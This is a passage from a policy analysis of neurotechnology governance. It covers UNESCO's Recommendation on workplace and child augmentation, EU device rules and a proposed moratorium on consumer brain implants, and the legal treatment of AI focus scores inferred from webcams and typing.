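Paragraph 124 covers employers who want staff to wear neurotechnology headsets. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO, states should allow this only after consultation and joint decision-making with workers and their collective bodies. Each worker must then opt in with free and informed consent, and may opt out at any time.

Co-decision is the most interesting of these safeguards, and it was not in the draft's section on work. Neither of the two competing workers in the earlier example can end the race by refusing alone, but a works council or union can refuse for everybody. However, the paragraph covers only what an employer deploys, so even if workers collectively veto the company's headsets, each of them can still buy a stimulator to use at home.

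Individual opt-in protects workers less once the collective has agreed. As the example of the four focus scores showed, workers with good scores gain by sharing them, which makes those who hold back look worse. The draft said that employees who opted out must face no "negative consequences or discrimination". The brochure's account of paragraph 124 includes the right to opt out but not this guarantee. It does warn that workplace systems can create implicit pressure to comply and lead to discrimination against people who refuse.

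Under paragraph 124, deployment should also promote workers' health, well-being, privacy and safety. Read strictly, this would rule out a headset that an employer introduces only to raise output. Yet the brochure lists better concentration through neurofeedback among the benefits of neurotechnology at work, and an employer could easily present a focus headband to staff as a well-being measure. The draft would have made this harder, because it allowed only purposes that "demonstrably enhance" workplace safety, well-being and dignity, and excluded raising productivity at the expense of employees' health (§146).

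Under paragraphs 125 and 128, states should prohibit employers from collecting or using neural data for purposes that are illegitimate or that workers have not agreed to, and from collecting it outside the workplace and working hours. Employers should share such data outside the business only with workers' explicit approval and a legal basis. *Closed-loop cognitive state control*, a paper proposing a system to keep people in high-performance mental states, interprets the Recommendation as warning specifically against monitoring productivity or profiling employees.

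These limits also apply to other data from which an employer could infer a mental state. The neural data rules of all four US states would not cover an employer who replaced a headband with webcam software, but a law that followed these paragraphs would.

### Can a rival exert "indirect pressure"?

According to Covington's summary, the Recommendation calls on states to prohibit indirect pressure, but the summary does not define the term. The phrase is the lawyers' paraphrase, so its exact wording is weak evidence of what UNESCO meant. Readers have to infer its likely meaning from the rest of the document and from what a government could realistically enforce.

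The clearest case is an employer who pays a bonus for wearing a headset. The employer hasn't ordered the worker to wear it, but has used its power over her to make her lose money if she refuses. The National Commissions' remark about implicit pressure at work fits this case well. Offering a discount only to customers who hand over their neural data is similar, and the Recommendation addresses that practice separately, in its paragraphs on data. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, points out that a right to refuse has little value if refusing brings a substantial disadvantage or leaves no equivalent alternative.

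There is some support for reading the phrase to also cover a colleague who privately uses a stimulator and performs better. The draft's concern with competitive disadvantage shows that the experts had this problem in mind. The brochure also says that children can face implicit coercion through peer pressure, and peers have no formal authority over one another.

The objections to the wide reading are stronger. A classmate who mocks a child for not wearing a headband is doing something to that child, whereas a colleague who works faster may not even know that anyone feels pressured. The wide reading is also hard to reconcile with the Recommendation's request that states decide which enhancement applications are acceptable. Almost any augmentation that works gives its user an advantage over somebody, so if that advantage counted as prohibited pressure, hardly any effective device could be acceptable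 for people who compete.

Fekete raises a further objection, one of principle, that the law should regulate conduct and not the mere possession of a capacity, because having exceptional powers of persuasion is no more manipulation than being strong is assault. On this view, a worker wrongs her colleague if she sabotages his work, but not if she improves her own concentration. The weakness of judging each user separately is that two people can both end up worse off though neither does anything wrong, as in the two-worker example.

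The design of a contest falls between the employer's bonus and the colleague's stimulator as a source of pressure. The organiser decides how large the prize is, how many people can win it and what counts as winning. A state could treat the organiser as exerting indirect pressure if these rules made augmentation hard to refuse. The Recommendation does not clearly require this, but it is a reasonable way to carry out the ban and gives regulators a specific party to hold responsible.

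In the two-worker example, the choice determines whether the workers adopt the device. Suppose the employer adds a bonus of 5 for wearing it, which raises the gain from adopting it from 10 to 15. Banning the bonus returns the gain to 10, and both workers still adopt. Suppose instead that the promotion is worth 60 rather than 100, and the employer divides the remaining 40 equally between the workers as ordinary pay. A 30-percentage-point increase in the chance of promotion is then worth 18, less than the device's cost of 20. Neither worker adopts it, and each can expect 50, as before the device existed.

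Smaller prizes don't require inspectors to find out who uses what, but they give people less reason to work hard in ways the employer and the public want. A state that regulated pay structures because of brain stimulators would also meet fierce resistance.

| Meaning of indirect pressure | What a state would have to enact | Effect in the two-worker example |
|---|---|---|
| An employer rewards use or penalises refusal | A ban on requesting, rewarding or relying on use, with protection for people who refuse | Removes the employer's bonus, but both workers still adopt |
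| The rules of a contest make refusal costly | Limits on prizes, or on how employers and examiners choose winners | Ends the race if the advantage becomes worth less than the cost |
| A rival's use creates a disadvantage | Limits on use, with detection and penalties | Ends the race if the expected penalty exceeds 10 |

Governments can draw on two existing proposals for regulating employers. A pending Illinois bill would forbid employers from basing decisions on neurotechnology data or tying pay and benefits to the use of neurotechnology. The Australian Human Rights Commission goes further, recommending a ban on neurotechnology at work except to address the most serious safety risks in high-risk industries, Disability Insider reports. Neither proposal would protect a worker who has to compete with a colleague who trains with a stimulator at home.

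To act against that colleague, a state would have to restrict private use and then find the users. Examiners could ban devices from the examination hall, but this would not stop a candidate from practising with stimulation in the weeks beforehand. A test for past stimulation, if one were developed, would probably require the kind of neural data that the Recommendation asks states to protect. A government that interpreted indirect pressure in its widest sense would therefore soon conflict with the provisions on mental privacy.

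The clause on equal opportunity is a better basis for acting against a rival's use, because it covers the enhancement itself, whether or not anyone exerts pressure. If only one of the two workers can afford the device, a state could reasonably call the other's lower chance of promotion a loss of equal opportunity. But once both have the device, the clause no longer helps them, even though each is worse off than at the start.

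Some pressure to augment cognition would come from advances in AI rather than from other people. Fekete suggests that as machine intelligence grows, people may have to enlarge their own capacities if that is the only way to benefit from it and still decide what it is for. A government cannot prohibit this pressure, since nobody is applying it, and could only influence how quickly AI develops or how much people need to keep up.

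### Healthy children and unequal access

The rule for children deals with competition more simply. Paragraph 118 says that nobody should use neurotechnology on children "with full health and cognitive function" for non-therapeutic performance optimisation. The *Nature* group requested this kind of limit on use in 2017. It applies to a child's competitors as well as to schools, so if every family obeyed it, no healthy pupil would fall behind because her classmates wore stimulators. The draft's section on children had no such rule.

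Under the exceptions, states may permit well-justified and scientifically proven applications that serve a child's best interests, such as help for students with learning difficulties. This would give parents who want an advantage for their child a reason to seek a diagnosis. It is unclear whether the rule covers an attention-monitoring headband, which records brain activity but does not alter it. If a school uses the recordings to make healthy pupils concentrate harder, though, the purpose is surely performance optimisation.

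Under the Recommendation, pupils should also be able to decide about neurotechnology without explicit or implicit coercion. The draft was more concrete, stating that schools could not offer undue incentives for taking part or impose academic penalties for refusing. A government could copy that rule almost directly into an education act.

For adults, the main provision on inequality is paragraph 156, which the negotiators carried over from the draft with little apparent change. Under it, laws and policies on enhancement should not worsen social inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity. A government could satisfy this equally well by giving everyone a device or by keeping devices from everyone. Both would prevent a divide between users and non-users, but they would have opposite effects on competitive pressure.

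Other parts of the Recommendation suggest that the negotiators did not intend states to subsidize augmentation. States should give priority to equitable access to reliable, evidence-based neurotechnology, "especially for human health and the common good" (§29, §81). CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* accordingly describes the aim as equitable access to therapeutic technologies. The draft was more explicit, calling for resources to go to prevention, diagnosis, treatment, assistance and rehabilitation rather than to consumer products. Bulgaria welcomed this priority in its comments.

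This promise is narrower than the fair access to augmentation on Yuste's list of neurorights. A paralysed person who needs a brain-computer interface has a strong claim under the Recommendation, but a healthy worker who cannot afford a stimulator like her colleague's has at most an argument about equal opportunity. The narrower promise is arguably wise while devices bring healthy users so little benefit, and it avoids using public money to draw more people into a race to augment themselves.

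### Does the Recommendation cover an AI assistant?

The Recommendation's ethical principles for neurotechnology also apply to any data that could be used to infer a mental state, whether the data come from the nervous system directly, indirectly or not at all (paragraph 17, cited in Horiuchi). States should also consider treating all these data as sensitive. The National Commissions give eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples. The draft's longer list included typing patterns, voice, gait and facial expressions.

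UNESCO also addresses AI, under what it calls the convergence of technologies. According to the draft, AI can make neurotechnology faster, cheaper and more precise, but increases the risks of bias, opacity and manipulation. The draft also included suggested guidelines for training AI models on neural data. The algorithm that chose each user's current in the home stimulation study would clearly fall within this scope, as would software that calculates a focus score from an EEG signal.

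The 2025 draft that Feinholz presented defined neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that "directly" measure, predict or modulate the nervous system, among other functions. An AI assistant that drafts reports or answers questions falls outside this definition because it affects its user's brain only through what she reads or hears. According to the 2024 draft, even sensors that collect indirect data are not neurotechnology in themselves, though they raise similar ethical issues.

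The same assistant can still come under the data provisions. Suppose an employer's assistant tracks how quickly a worker types and reports to her manager that she seems tired. The provisions on sensitive data and the limits on employers should then apply, because the assistant is handling data from which her mental state can be inferred. They probably do not apply if it only uses her words to write a better letter.

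Many real cases will fall between these two. An assistant might detect irritation in a message and reply more gently, without storing a score or telling anyone. Horiuchi observes that the Recommendation has no operational trigger, meaning a test for when a product comes under special duties. He proposes a test that would require somebody to present the output as evidence about an identifiable person's mind, or to treat it that way in practice. A general ability to draw such conclusions would not be enough.

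The Recommendation's clause on direct and indirect pressure concerns neurotechnological enhancement. It would not apply to an employer who insisted that staff use an AI assistant, or promoted only those who did, even though this would press them to augment their work. The wide data provisions cover much of what AI may infer about a worker, but the Recommendation covers little of the pressure on her to use AI.

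European advisers have also questioned whether regulating devices and data is enough. On 8 September 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, issued a statement on "neuro-AI". ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) reports that the statement shifts the focus from individual devices and the privacy of neural data, because companies can combine such data and reuse them to build AI for other settings.

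### Implementation by December 2026

In the Recommendation's first year, no country appears to have enacted a ban on indirect pressure to augment, which is unsurprising because few had relevant laws to build on. JURIST's *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology and neurodata raises privacy concerns* reported in October 2025 that most countries had not legislated on neurorights at all. Even Chile's bill, which started five years before the Recommendation, is unfinished.

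The work so far has mostly been explanation and preparation. In March 2026 the three National Commissions published their brochure to help governments turn the text into policy (UK National Commission for UNESCO, 2026). In Canada, York University and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, have begun a 16-month pilot on governing AI and neurotechnology. Burns (2026) writes in *The need to build governance rails for AI and neurotechnology* that the pilot will connect United Nations standards with other levels of governance.

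UNESCO has promised governments training for officials and separate methods for assessing their readiness and the ethical impact of neurotechnology. It offers similar help with its 2021 recommendation on AI and, at the time of the neurotechnology vote, said it was supporting more than 80 countries in bringing those principles into national law. This precedent is promising, but the AI recommendation was already four years old by then, and countries that receive support may not pass laws.

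The Recommendation may have the least influence in the United States, where many neurotechnology companies are based. In July 2025, before the vote on the Recommendation, the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. American states can still borrow from the text, and American companies that sell abroad would have to follow any national laws based on it.

A government that wanted to regulate augmentation first could start by sorting applications into acceptable, conditional and forbidden. It would need evidence on each device's benefits to healthy users, its risks and the settings in which people compete. For example, a meditation headband might be acceptable, a stimulator conditional and an implant for a healthy child forbidden.

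### The UN and OECD reports of October 2026

Two other international reports received attention in October 2026, and published accounts of them contain almost nothing on augmentation. The UN Secretary-General's report A/81/351, dated 27 August, deals with neurotechnology in justice systems. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) describes ten non-binding recommendations. Under these, states should prohibit compulsory or coercive use in the administration of justice, including brain-based lie detection and modulating a person's brain activity, and give neural data the highest level of legal protection.

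The report, which a senior UN human rights official presented to the General Assembly on 15 October, does concern consumer devices in one respect. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) describes its warning that governments could obtain recordings from headsets sold for gaming, wellness or productivity and use them in court. A headband bought to improve concentration might therefore produce evidence against its wearer.

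The Recommendation treats justice settings as coercive by nature, so it says that any claimed consent should meet the highest evidentiary standard and that the person should have access to an independent lawyer. Inside BCI gives the example of India, where police may use a brain-wave test on a suspect who agrees to it before a magistrate, and where some suspects request the test to clear their names. If innocent people volunteer, a refusal can start to look suspicious, much as a worker's refusal to share her focus score does. Strict consent rules make sure that a suspect really agreed, but they do not remove this indirect pressure to agree.

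The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, published a paper on governing neural data the same month. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the paper draws on a study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. The companies classify inferred data, such as emotions predicted by an AI model, separately from physiological recordings. Most had dealt with medical device regulators, but almost none had dealt with data protection authorities, which suggests that privacy law is not yet part of their routine.

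According to LaCasse, the paper recommends clearer legal categories, common technical standards, secure sharing and international cooperation. LaCasse's summary of the recommendations does not mention augmentation. However, the OECD's page on responsible innovation lists cognitive enhancement among the developments whose risks governments should identify before harm occurs.

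## European device rules and the proposed moratorium on consumer brain implants

Since June 2023, the European Union's medical device rules have also applied to brain stimulators that people buy for concentration, gaming or relaxation, so companies must look for harm before selling them. These rules restrict the device itself, whatever the company does with the data, but they leave out implants. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, propose that companies should not sell implants to healthy people until there is a reliable way to test what they do to the mind.

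### How a stimulator comes under medical device law

A product normally counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which is why Emotiv's headset fell outside Chile's device rules. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation follows the same principle, but its Annex XVI extends the rules to certain products without a medical purpose, such as equipment for liposuction and tattoo removal. The list includes equipment that sends electrical currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change neuronal activity, so it covers tDCS.

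The Regulation began to apply to these products only after the European Commission wrote detailed safety requirements for them in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346* (2022), which took effect on 22 June 2023. Blasi Casagran, in *Neurotechnology and Human Rights in Europe*, calls these rules the world's first binding regulation of non-medical neurotechnology. Chile's constitutional amendment is older but sets no product standards.

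A companion regulation put brain stimulators in class III, the highest of four risk classes. The European Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission* quotes its reasons, which include headaches, seizures, atypical brain development and the concern that unintended changes in the brain may be hard to reverse.

### What the maker has to prove

Before selling a class III stimulator, a company must satisfy a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state to check devices. A stimulator without a medical purpose faces a safety standard that is in one respect stricter than the one for medical devices, where a benefit to the patient can justify a serious risk. It must present no risk, or no more than the maximum acceptable risk "consistent with a high level of protection" for health and safety.

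The company must list the hazards of its device, including those from foreseeable misuse, and estimate how likely and how severe each is. It must reduce them through safer design before it relies on warnings. For brain stimulators, the hazards include psychological harm, long-term changes in brain function and a decline in brain regions the device does not stimulate. The company must also consider the risks to people who use a stimulator after drinking alcohol or use several at once.

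The required safeguards include a lock against unauthorised use, an emergency stop and an automatic shut-off if the current is too high or use goes on too long. The instructions must exclude people under 18, pregnant women and people with epilepsy or sleep disorders, among other groups, unless there is specific evidence that use is safe for them.

Companies generally cannot use results from patients in place of results from healthy users, so the European Commission expects them to run clinical investigations of the non-medical product. Stimulators lawfully on sale before June 2023 may stay on the market for some years if they meet certain conditions. The original deadline for those under clinical investigation was June 2028, but the Commission's list of measures, *Medical Devices regulations*, records a later amendment to the transition rules. European buyers may therefore still find stimulators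 that no notified body has approved.

The clinical data must cover performance as well as safety, and the instructions must explain which non-medical effect the user can expect. A company that promises better concentration should therefore need evidence of it. This could reduce the pressure that exaggerated claims create. But the requirements set no minimum benefit, so a stimulator with a small average benefit might pass if its maker claimed no more than that.

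The rules can also raise or lower the cost of a device to its user, because testing makes it safer but more expensive. In the example of the two workers, the device costs its user 20, counting both price and health risk, and a better chance of promotion is worth 30. Suppose certification adds 7 to the price and removes 5 of the health risk. The cost rises to 22, both workers still buy the device, and each ends with 28 rather than 30. If certification adds 20 to the price and removes the same risk, the cost reaches 35, neither buys, and each keeps 50. An expensive approval procedure can therefore end the race, but only by accident, and it would also keep out a device that raised real output.

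### What the European rules leave out

| Product sold to a healthy adult | EU medical device rules | Proposed moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulator that sends current or magnetic fields through the skull | Class III | Not covered |
| Stimulator that uses ultrasound or light | Not on the list | Not covered |
| EEG headband that only records | Not on the list | Not covered |
| Brain implant | Outside the rules on brain stimulation | No sale until the conditions for lifting are met |
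| AI assistant | Not on the list | Not covered |

Antal (2025) points out in *Note of concern regarding the sources of scientific evidence* that ultrasound and light stimulation fall outside Annex XVI. Devices that stimulate the vagus nerve through the ear probably do too, because their current can work without crossing the skull. A company could therefore switch to a technique that the annex does not mention while keeping the same purpose and customers.

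Software that sets the strength of a stimulator's current, like the algorithm in the home stimulation study, should fall under the rules as part of the equipment. An AI assistant has no such connection to the brain. A separate EU law, the AI Act, regulates AI by its use.

Blasi Casagran also finds gaps in how the rules treat the devices they do cover. The rules do not address bias or effects on personal identity, and it is unclear whether "psychological risks" include the risk that a device reveals or manipulates its user's thoughts. They also do not address competition between users, so a notified body examines a stimulator's effects on the wearer but has no reason to consider its effects on the wearer's colleagues.

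### The dispute over class III

In January 2023, a neuroscience company that makes brain stimulators complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission had raised the devices' risk class at the request of six member states, relying on studies they supplied. According to the company, only five of those sources concerned brain stimulation. The newest dated from 2018 and the others from 2013 or 2014, although researchers publish more than a thousand relevant articles a year. The Commission had published its draft two weeks after receiving the request and invited comments during the summer holidays. Only four of the 21 responses dealt with brain stimulation. All four were highly critical, but the Commission did not change the draft.

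Three of those responses objected that a stimulator sold for non-medical use would be in a higher class than the same equipment in medicine. The Commission's answer was that consumers use the device without a health professional to notice when something goes wrong. The company mainly objected that notified bodies and ethics boards had begun to cite the listed risks against medical and research uses too. It did not ask for a lower class for non-medical use.

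In November 2023, the European Ombudsman found that the Commission had not checked whether the evidence was up to date and representative, and proposed that it do so. The finding concerned the procedure, not whether class III was correct. The following March, the Commission asked its scientific committee on health and emerging risks to study the question (European Commission, *Mandate on risks for the health*, 2024).

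The committee's preliminary opinion partly supports each side. According to the European Commission's *Public consultation*, the committee found strong evidence that electrical and magnetic stimulation is safe under professional supervision and current guidelines, but little information on non-medical use. It also raised concerns about people who stimulate their own brains at home with do-it-yourself equipment. The consultation closed on 2 February 2026. It is uncertain whether the committee has since issued a final opinion, and class III appears to remain in force.

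### The pending revision

The European Commission proposed a wider revision of medical device law in December 2025. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) aims to cut costs and delays. It would lower the risk class of some products, such as reusable surgical instruments, and let companies rely on a wider range of evidence. The Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025) would amend thirteen of the Regulation's annexes, but not Annex XVI, so brain stimulators would stay on its list. The looser rules on evidence might still make them easier to approve.

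The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) listed the proposal as ongoing in March. Its progress by December 2026 is uncertain. The existing rules apply until Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

Outside groups disagree about how the law should change. Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues, in *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, ask for a precautionary revision that separates therapy from enhancement. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards an EU Neurotechnology Strategy* argues that applying the whole Regulation to wellness devices would be disproportionate. It proposes lighter rules, including mandatory labels on safety, efficacy and data.

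### How close are consumer implants?

As of December 2026, no company appears to be selling a brain implant for augmentation, and the best-known developers are still working with patients. In 2025, Bublitz and colleagues wrote that the implants of Neuralink and its competitor Synchron largely worked in trials with people with disabilities, but saw no compelling use for them in anyone else. They also warned that the research behind such companies' claims is often unpublished.

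The companies' stated plans go further than these trials. Neuralink's 2024 progress update describes the ultimate goal as a "generalized input/output platform" for the whole brain, and Musk has said that the implants would go to patients first and then to the general population. Synchron threads its electrodes through blood vessels, which avoids open brain surgery. In August 2025 it showed a user controlling an iPad with the implant. It also wants to collect neural data from whole populations to train AI.

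The Centre for Future Generations reports that China was the first country to put a medical brain implant on the market. This presumably means a brain-computer interface, since doctors have long used implanted stimulators for Parkinson's disease. A consumer product is still some way off, because regulators would also need to know the risks for healthy people, who have less to gain from surgery than patients do.

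The EU puts non-medical scalp stimulators in its strictest device class, but its requirements for non-medical brain stimulation expressly exclude electrodes and sensors placed in the body. An implant sold for the same purpose would therefore face no EU rules written for it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration might claim authority over a consumer implant because it requires surgery, but Bublitz and colleagues found no specific rules there either.

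### The case for a moratorium

Bublitz has long defended people's freedom to alter their own minds, yet he proposes keeping consumer brain implants, one means of doing so, off the market. His argument begins with the connection an implant creates. People control most of what others learn about their thoughts because they choose what to say, but an implant can read signals that its user neither controls nor notices. An implant that stimulates the brain also bypasses the senses through which its user would normally filter what reaches her.

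Bublitz and colleagues also associate existing digital products with overuse, weaker attention and loss of skills. They admit that the evidence on many of these effects is inconclusive, but consider this a reason for caution, since nobody can make an informed choice about a device whose effects are unknown. A closer connection to the brain would probably make any such harm worse.

The legal argument relies on states' existing duties to protect privacy, health and mental integrity, so it needs no new neurorights. The paper concludes that leaving consumer implants without specific rules falls short of these duties. It also argues that regulators should act before sales begin, because lawsuits would come too late for people already harmed, and restrictions become much harder once people depend on a technology, as they do on smartphones.

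The paper therefore proposes a mandatory test before sale and a moratorium until the test exists. Its proposal for children is less consistent. The abstract calls for a ban on implantable consumer devices, but the main text extends the ban to non-medical neurodevices in general unless companies can show that they are largely free of risk. UNESCO's limit for healthy children is similarly broad. The paper overstates the European rule when it says the EU has already prohibited brain stimulation for children, since the rule allows an exception for specific evidence of safe use.

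### Testing for effects on the mind

The proposed test, a mental impact assessment, would check for harmful effects on thought, emotion and behaviour under realistic conditions of use. Ordinary clinical trials might miss subtle changes, so researchers would also interview users in depth about their experience. Companies would have to keep monitoring after sale. The paper recommends considering public funding, with open publication of the results, because otherwise only large companies might be able to afford the test.

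No working version exists, and according to the paper, developing one could take years. The conditions for lifting the moratorium are also hard to meet. One is a better understanding of the devices' effects on society, but some of these effects appear only when many people use a device, which the moratorium would prevent. Studies of patients with implants would help, but results from medical use may not apply to consumers, according to the paper. A government would eventually have to allow limited sales without knowing everything it wanted to know.

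Somebody must also decide which mental changes count as harmful. An implant might make a worker calmer and less ambitious, and she might be delighted with the result. Fekete points out that her satisfaction would be a product of the change, so it cannot separately prove that the change was good. But if the assessors overrule her, they are choosing what kind of mind she should have. The assessment could avoid much of this difficulty by focusing on effects that users did not expect or cannot reverse.

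The moratorium would cover only implants, but the paper suggests that the assessment might later extend to other digital technologies. These could include AI assistants, whose effects on a user's reasoning raise some of the same questions.

### Objections to the moratorium

A moratorium delays benefits as well as harms. Bublitz and colleagues reply that they see no pressing social need for non-medical implants and that research for patients could continue. This reply is convincing for present devices, which offer healthy people almost nothing. It is weaker for later devices, because one that added more real output than it cost would leave both workers in the example better off. A moratorium could also reduce funding for medical devices. Neuralink has raised more than a billion dollars with a mission that extends to the general population, and some investors might withdraw if that market closed.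 Bublitz and colleagues say non-medical devices are too peripheral for this to slow the field, but they give no estimate.

The objection from liberty is more fundamental. Fekete accepts that regulators may demand evidence of safety and of the promised effect, but asks why an official norm should limit an adult who understands the uncertainties and wants to change anyway. A moratorium overrides that adult's choice even if she harms nobody. Its defenders can answer that she cannot yet understand risks that no one has measured, and that her buying an implant may make it harder for others to refuse one. The first answer justifies a delay but not a permanent ban, while the second would apply even to a perfectly safe implant.

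People might also travel abroad for the operation. Suppose a promotion is worth 100 to a worker, and an implant raises her chance of getting it from 50% to 95%. The implant is then worth 45 to her, so she would buy one at home if its price and health risk together amount to 40. If a moratorium forces her to go abroad, and the trip adds 10, the total of 50 exceeds the benefit and she goes without the implant. But if the promotion is worth 200, the implant is worth 90 and she makes the trip. The moratorium would then deter most people while leaving the greatest advantage to those who compete for the largest rewards and can afford to travel.

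The paper therefore calls for a common international position, and suggests that many governments and a large majority of the world's population might support its proposal. It cites China's 2024 ethics guidelines, which call for "moderation" and strict regulation of augmenting brain-computer interfaces. But they allow research on augmentation, and the Centre for Future Generations reports that China treats the technology as a strategic industry, with targets for 2027 and 2030. The paper also acknowledges that US rules are more liberal and that enhancement was a major dispute in the UNESCO negotiations. Agreement on a moratorium looks unlikely soon.

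The boundary between therapy and augmentation would be hard to apply even within one country. A paralysed patient might use an approved implant to work faster than her colleagues, and a doctor might offer the same implant to someone with mild attention problems. Bublitz and colleagues defend the boundary between implants and external devices as practical, since implants are usually more powerful. That boundary determines which devices the moratorium covers but not which uses are medical, so regulators would have to approve implants for named conditions and monitor how doctors used them.

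### Why doping rules are hard to copy at work

Bublitz and colleagues compare competitive pressure with doping in sport, since workers might accept harm to their health to keep up. They conclude that regulation should ensure safety and efficacy and prevent people from taking undue risks to compete, but they leave open where to draw the limit. Safety rules would reduce the danger but would not remove the competitive pressure.

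Sport goes further and bans the substances themselves. The ban relieves the pressure only if athletes can trust that it also binds their rivals, and it depends on conditions that are mostly absent at work.

| What the ban needs | Elite sport | Labour market |
|---|---|---|
| A defined contest | Events with fixed rules and a ranking | Continuous competition for jobs, pay and promotion, by criteria that employers choose |
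| Detection | Blood and urine tests, in and out of competition | No routine tests for augmentation |
| A common authority | A shared anti-doping code across many sports and countries | Separate employers and national laws |

Of these, a labour market comes closest to having a common authority, because a state can bind every employer in its territory, though not a foreign company that competes for the same contract. Detection varies with the device. A scan would reveal many implants but not past training with a stimulator, and compulsory scans would be a serious intrusion.

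A moratorium on sales avoids part of the detection problem. A brain implant needs a specialised manufacturer and a surgeon, so a government can supervise a small number of companies and clinics instead of examining workers. Scalp stimulators would be much harder to control, because people can build them at home. A moratorium is also easier to introduce now, while hardly anyone has an advantage to give up.

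The lack of a defined contest is harder to overcome, because work has a purpose beyond deciding who is best. The public gains little if every runner in a race becomes 5% faster, since the ranking stays the same, but patients benefit if every surgeon makes 5% fewer mistakes, even if the surgeons' ranking doesn't change. A doping-style ban therefore suits a competitive entrance examination, where rank is most of what matters, much better than the job that follows.

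## AI that infers mental states without reading the brain

Rules for stimulators and implants do not affect an employer who estimates workers' concentration with an office laptop's webcam. Software can calculate a focus score from a worker's face and typing, and her manager can use it the same way as a score from an EEG headband. The law may still treat the two scores differently, because most neurorights laws protect information from the nervous system rather than conclusions about the mind. This gap also matters for augmentation, because workers who are ranked by concentration have a new reason to buy a device that promises to improve it.

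### How software estimates a mental state

A webcam program usually starts by locating points on the face, which it uses to measure where the person is looking, how often she blinks and how her head moves. Typing programs measure the intervals between keystrokes, the pauses and the corrections, and voice programs measure pitch, loudness and pace. To connect these measurements to mental states, developers record people and assess their state in some other way, for instance by asking whether their minds wandered or by having observers rate them. They then train a model to predict those assessments from the measurements.

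A model trained on observers' judgments of attention learns to reproduce those judgments, which may differ from the person's actual attention. If the observers assumed that attentive people look at the screen, people will score higher when they look at it, and a worker who thinks best while staring out of the window will seem distracted.

Consumer products increasingly contain sensors that can be used to infer mental states. A World Economic Forum article (2025) notes that eye tracking in headsets can reveal attention and mental load, and that heart-rate variability is a sign of stress. It argues for rules that apply to every kind of sensor. One of its authors heads the brain-implant company Synchron, which might benefit if legislators stopped singling out neural data, but the article is right that other sensors can also reveal mental states.

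### How accurate are the scores?

Faces are an unreliable guide to emotion. Horiuchi cites a 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues, which found that facial movements sometimes accompany particular emotions but vary with the person, the culture and the context. A frown can mean annoyance or hard thought, so it is an ambiguous signal for a focus score.

Language models have had modest success at inferring personality from written text. In a 2024 study, Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 200 of a person's old Facebook posts and had them estimate personality traits. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own reports, and accuracy varied with age, gender and the number of posts. If the scores follow a bell curve, models with that correlation would rank two randomly chosen people correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a poor basis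 for choosing between two candidates, though current models may do better, since both of these are now several generations old.

Smartphones provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Balliu and colleagues used data that phones collect in the background to predict how the severity of a person's depression would change over time. But deciding whether to promote someone requires comparing her with her coworkers, which is a different task from tracking changes in one person.

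A program's alerts can also be less reliable at work than in tests. Suppose a program correctly classifies 90% of distracted minutes and 90% of attentive ones, and sends an alert for each minute it classifies as distracted. In a test where people are distracted half the time, 90% of its alerts are right. But a worker who is distracted for 10 minutes in 100 will trigger 9 correct alerts and 9 false ones, so half the alerts about her are wrong. Brain recordings have the same problem, because what can be inferred from any signal depends partly on how common the mental state is.

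### One focus score from two sources

Suppose an employer installs software that turns webcam images and typing rhythm into an hourly focus score and uses it to decide whom to promote. The table compares this score with one from an EEG headband that uses AI.

| Law | Score from an EEG headband | Score from webcam and typing |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy act | Sensitive personal information | Usually ordinary personal information |
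| California's AB 1883, from January 2027 | Employer may not collect the neural data, with some exceptions | Banned only if focus is an "emotional state" |
| Chile's constitution | Probably protected as information from brain activity | No special protection |
| EU AI Act | Banned at work only if focus counts as an emotion | Banned at work only if focus counts as an emotion |

California's privacy act does not count the webcam score as neural data, because the score is inferred from nonneural information. The worker can still ask to see it and opt out of its sale, but she cannot limit its use unless it reveals something else on the act's list of sensitive information, such as her health.

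On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a California employment law that will give workers more protection. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1883* (2026) forbids employers, with certain exceptions, to use AI surveillance tools that collect neural data or recognise a person's emotional state. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance* (2026), the ban includes inferring or predicting emotional states and applies to both public and private employers. Employers may still monitor staff with tools that do none of these things.

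The source of the score will still matter. HR Dive reports that AB 1883 repeats the privacy act's exclusion for inferences from nonneural information. An employer will therefore have to stop using the headband but can perhaps keep the webcam. A frustration score from that webcam would clearly be illegal. A focus score is harder to classify because people do not usually call concentration an emotion, but a court might treat it as one if the software relied on signs of boredom or stress.

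Newsom also signed SB 947, which restricts automated discipline and dismissal. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate the result with other relevant information. The law starts on 1 July 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. It should help a worker whose employer wants to dismiss her for a low score, but not one who loses a promotion because of such a score.

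In Chile, even the headband's score is in what Stanford Law School calls a gray zone. The constitutional clause is probably broad enough to cover it, but the Supreme Court dealt most clearly with Emotiv's stored recordings and did not fully settle how to classify scores that software calculates from them.

The case for protecting the webcam score is weaker, since nobody measured brain activity to produce it. Chile's pending neuroprotection bill would not change this, because a webcam has no connection to the central nervous system. The worker would have to rely on her older rights to privacy and mental integrity, or on general data protection law.

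### The EU's bans on manipulation and emotion inference

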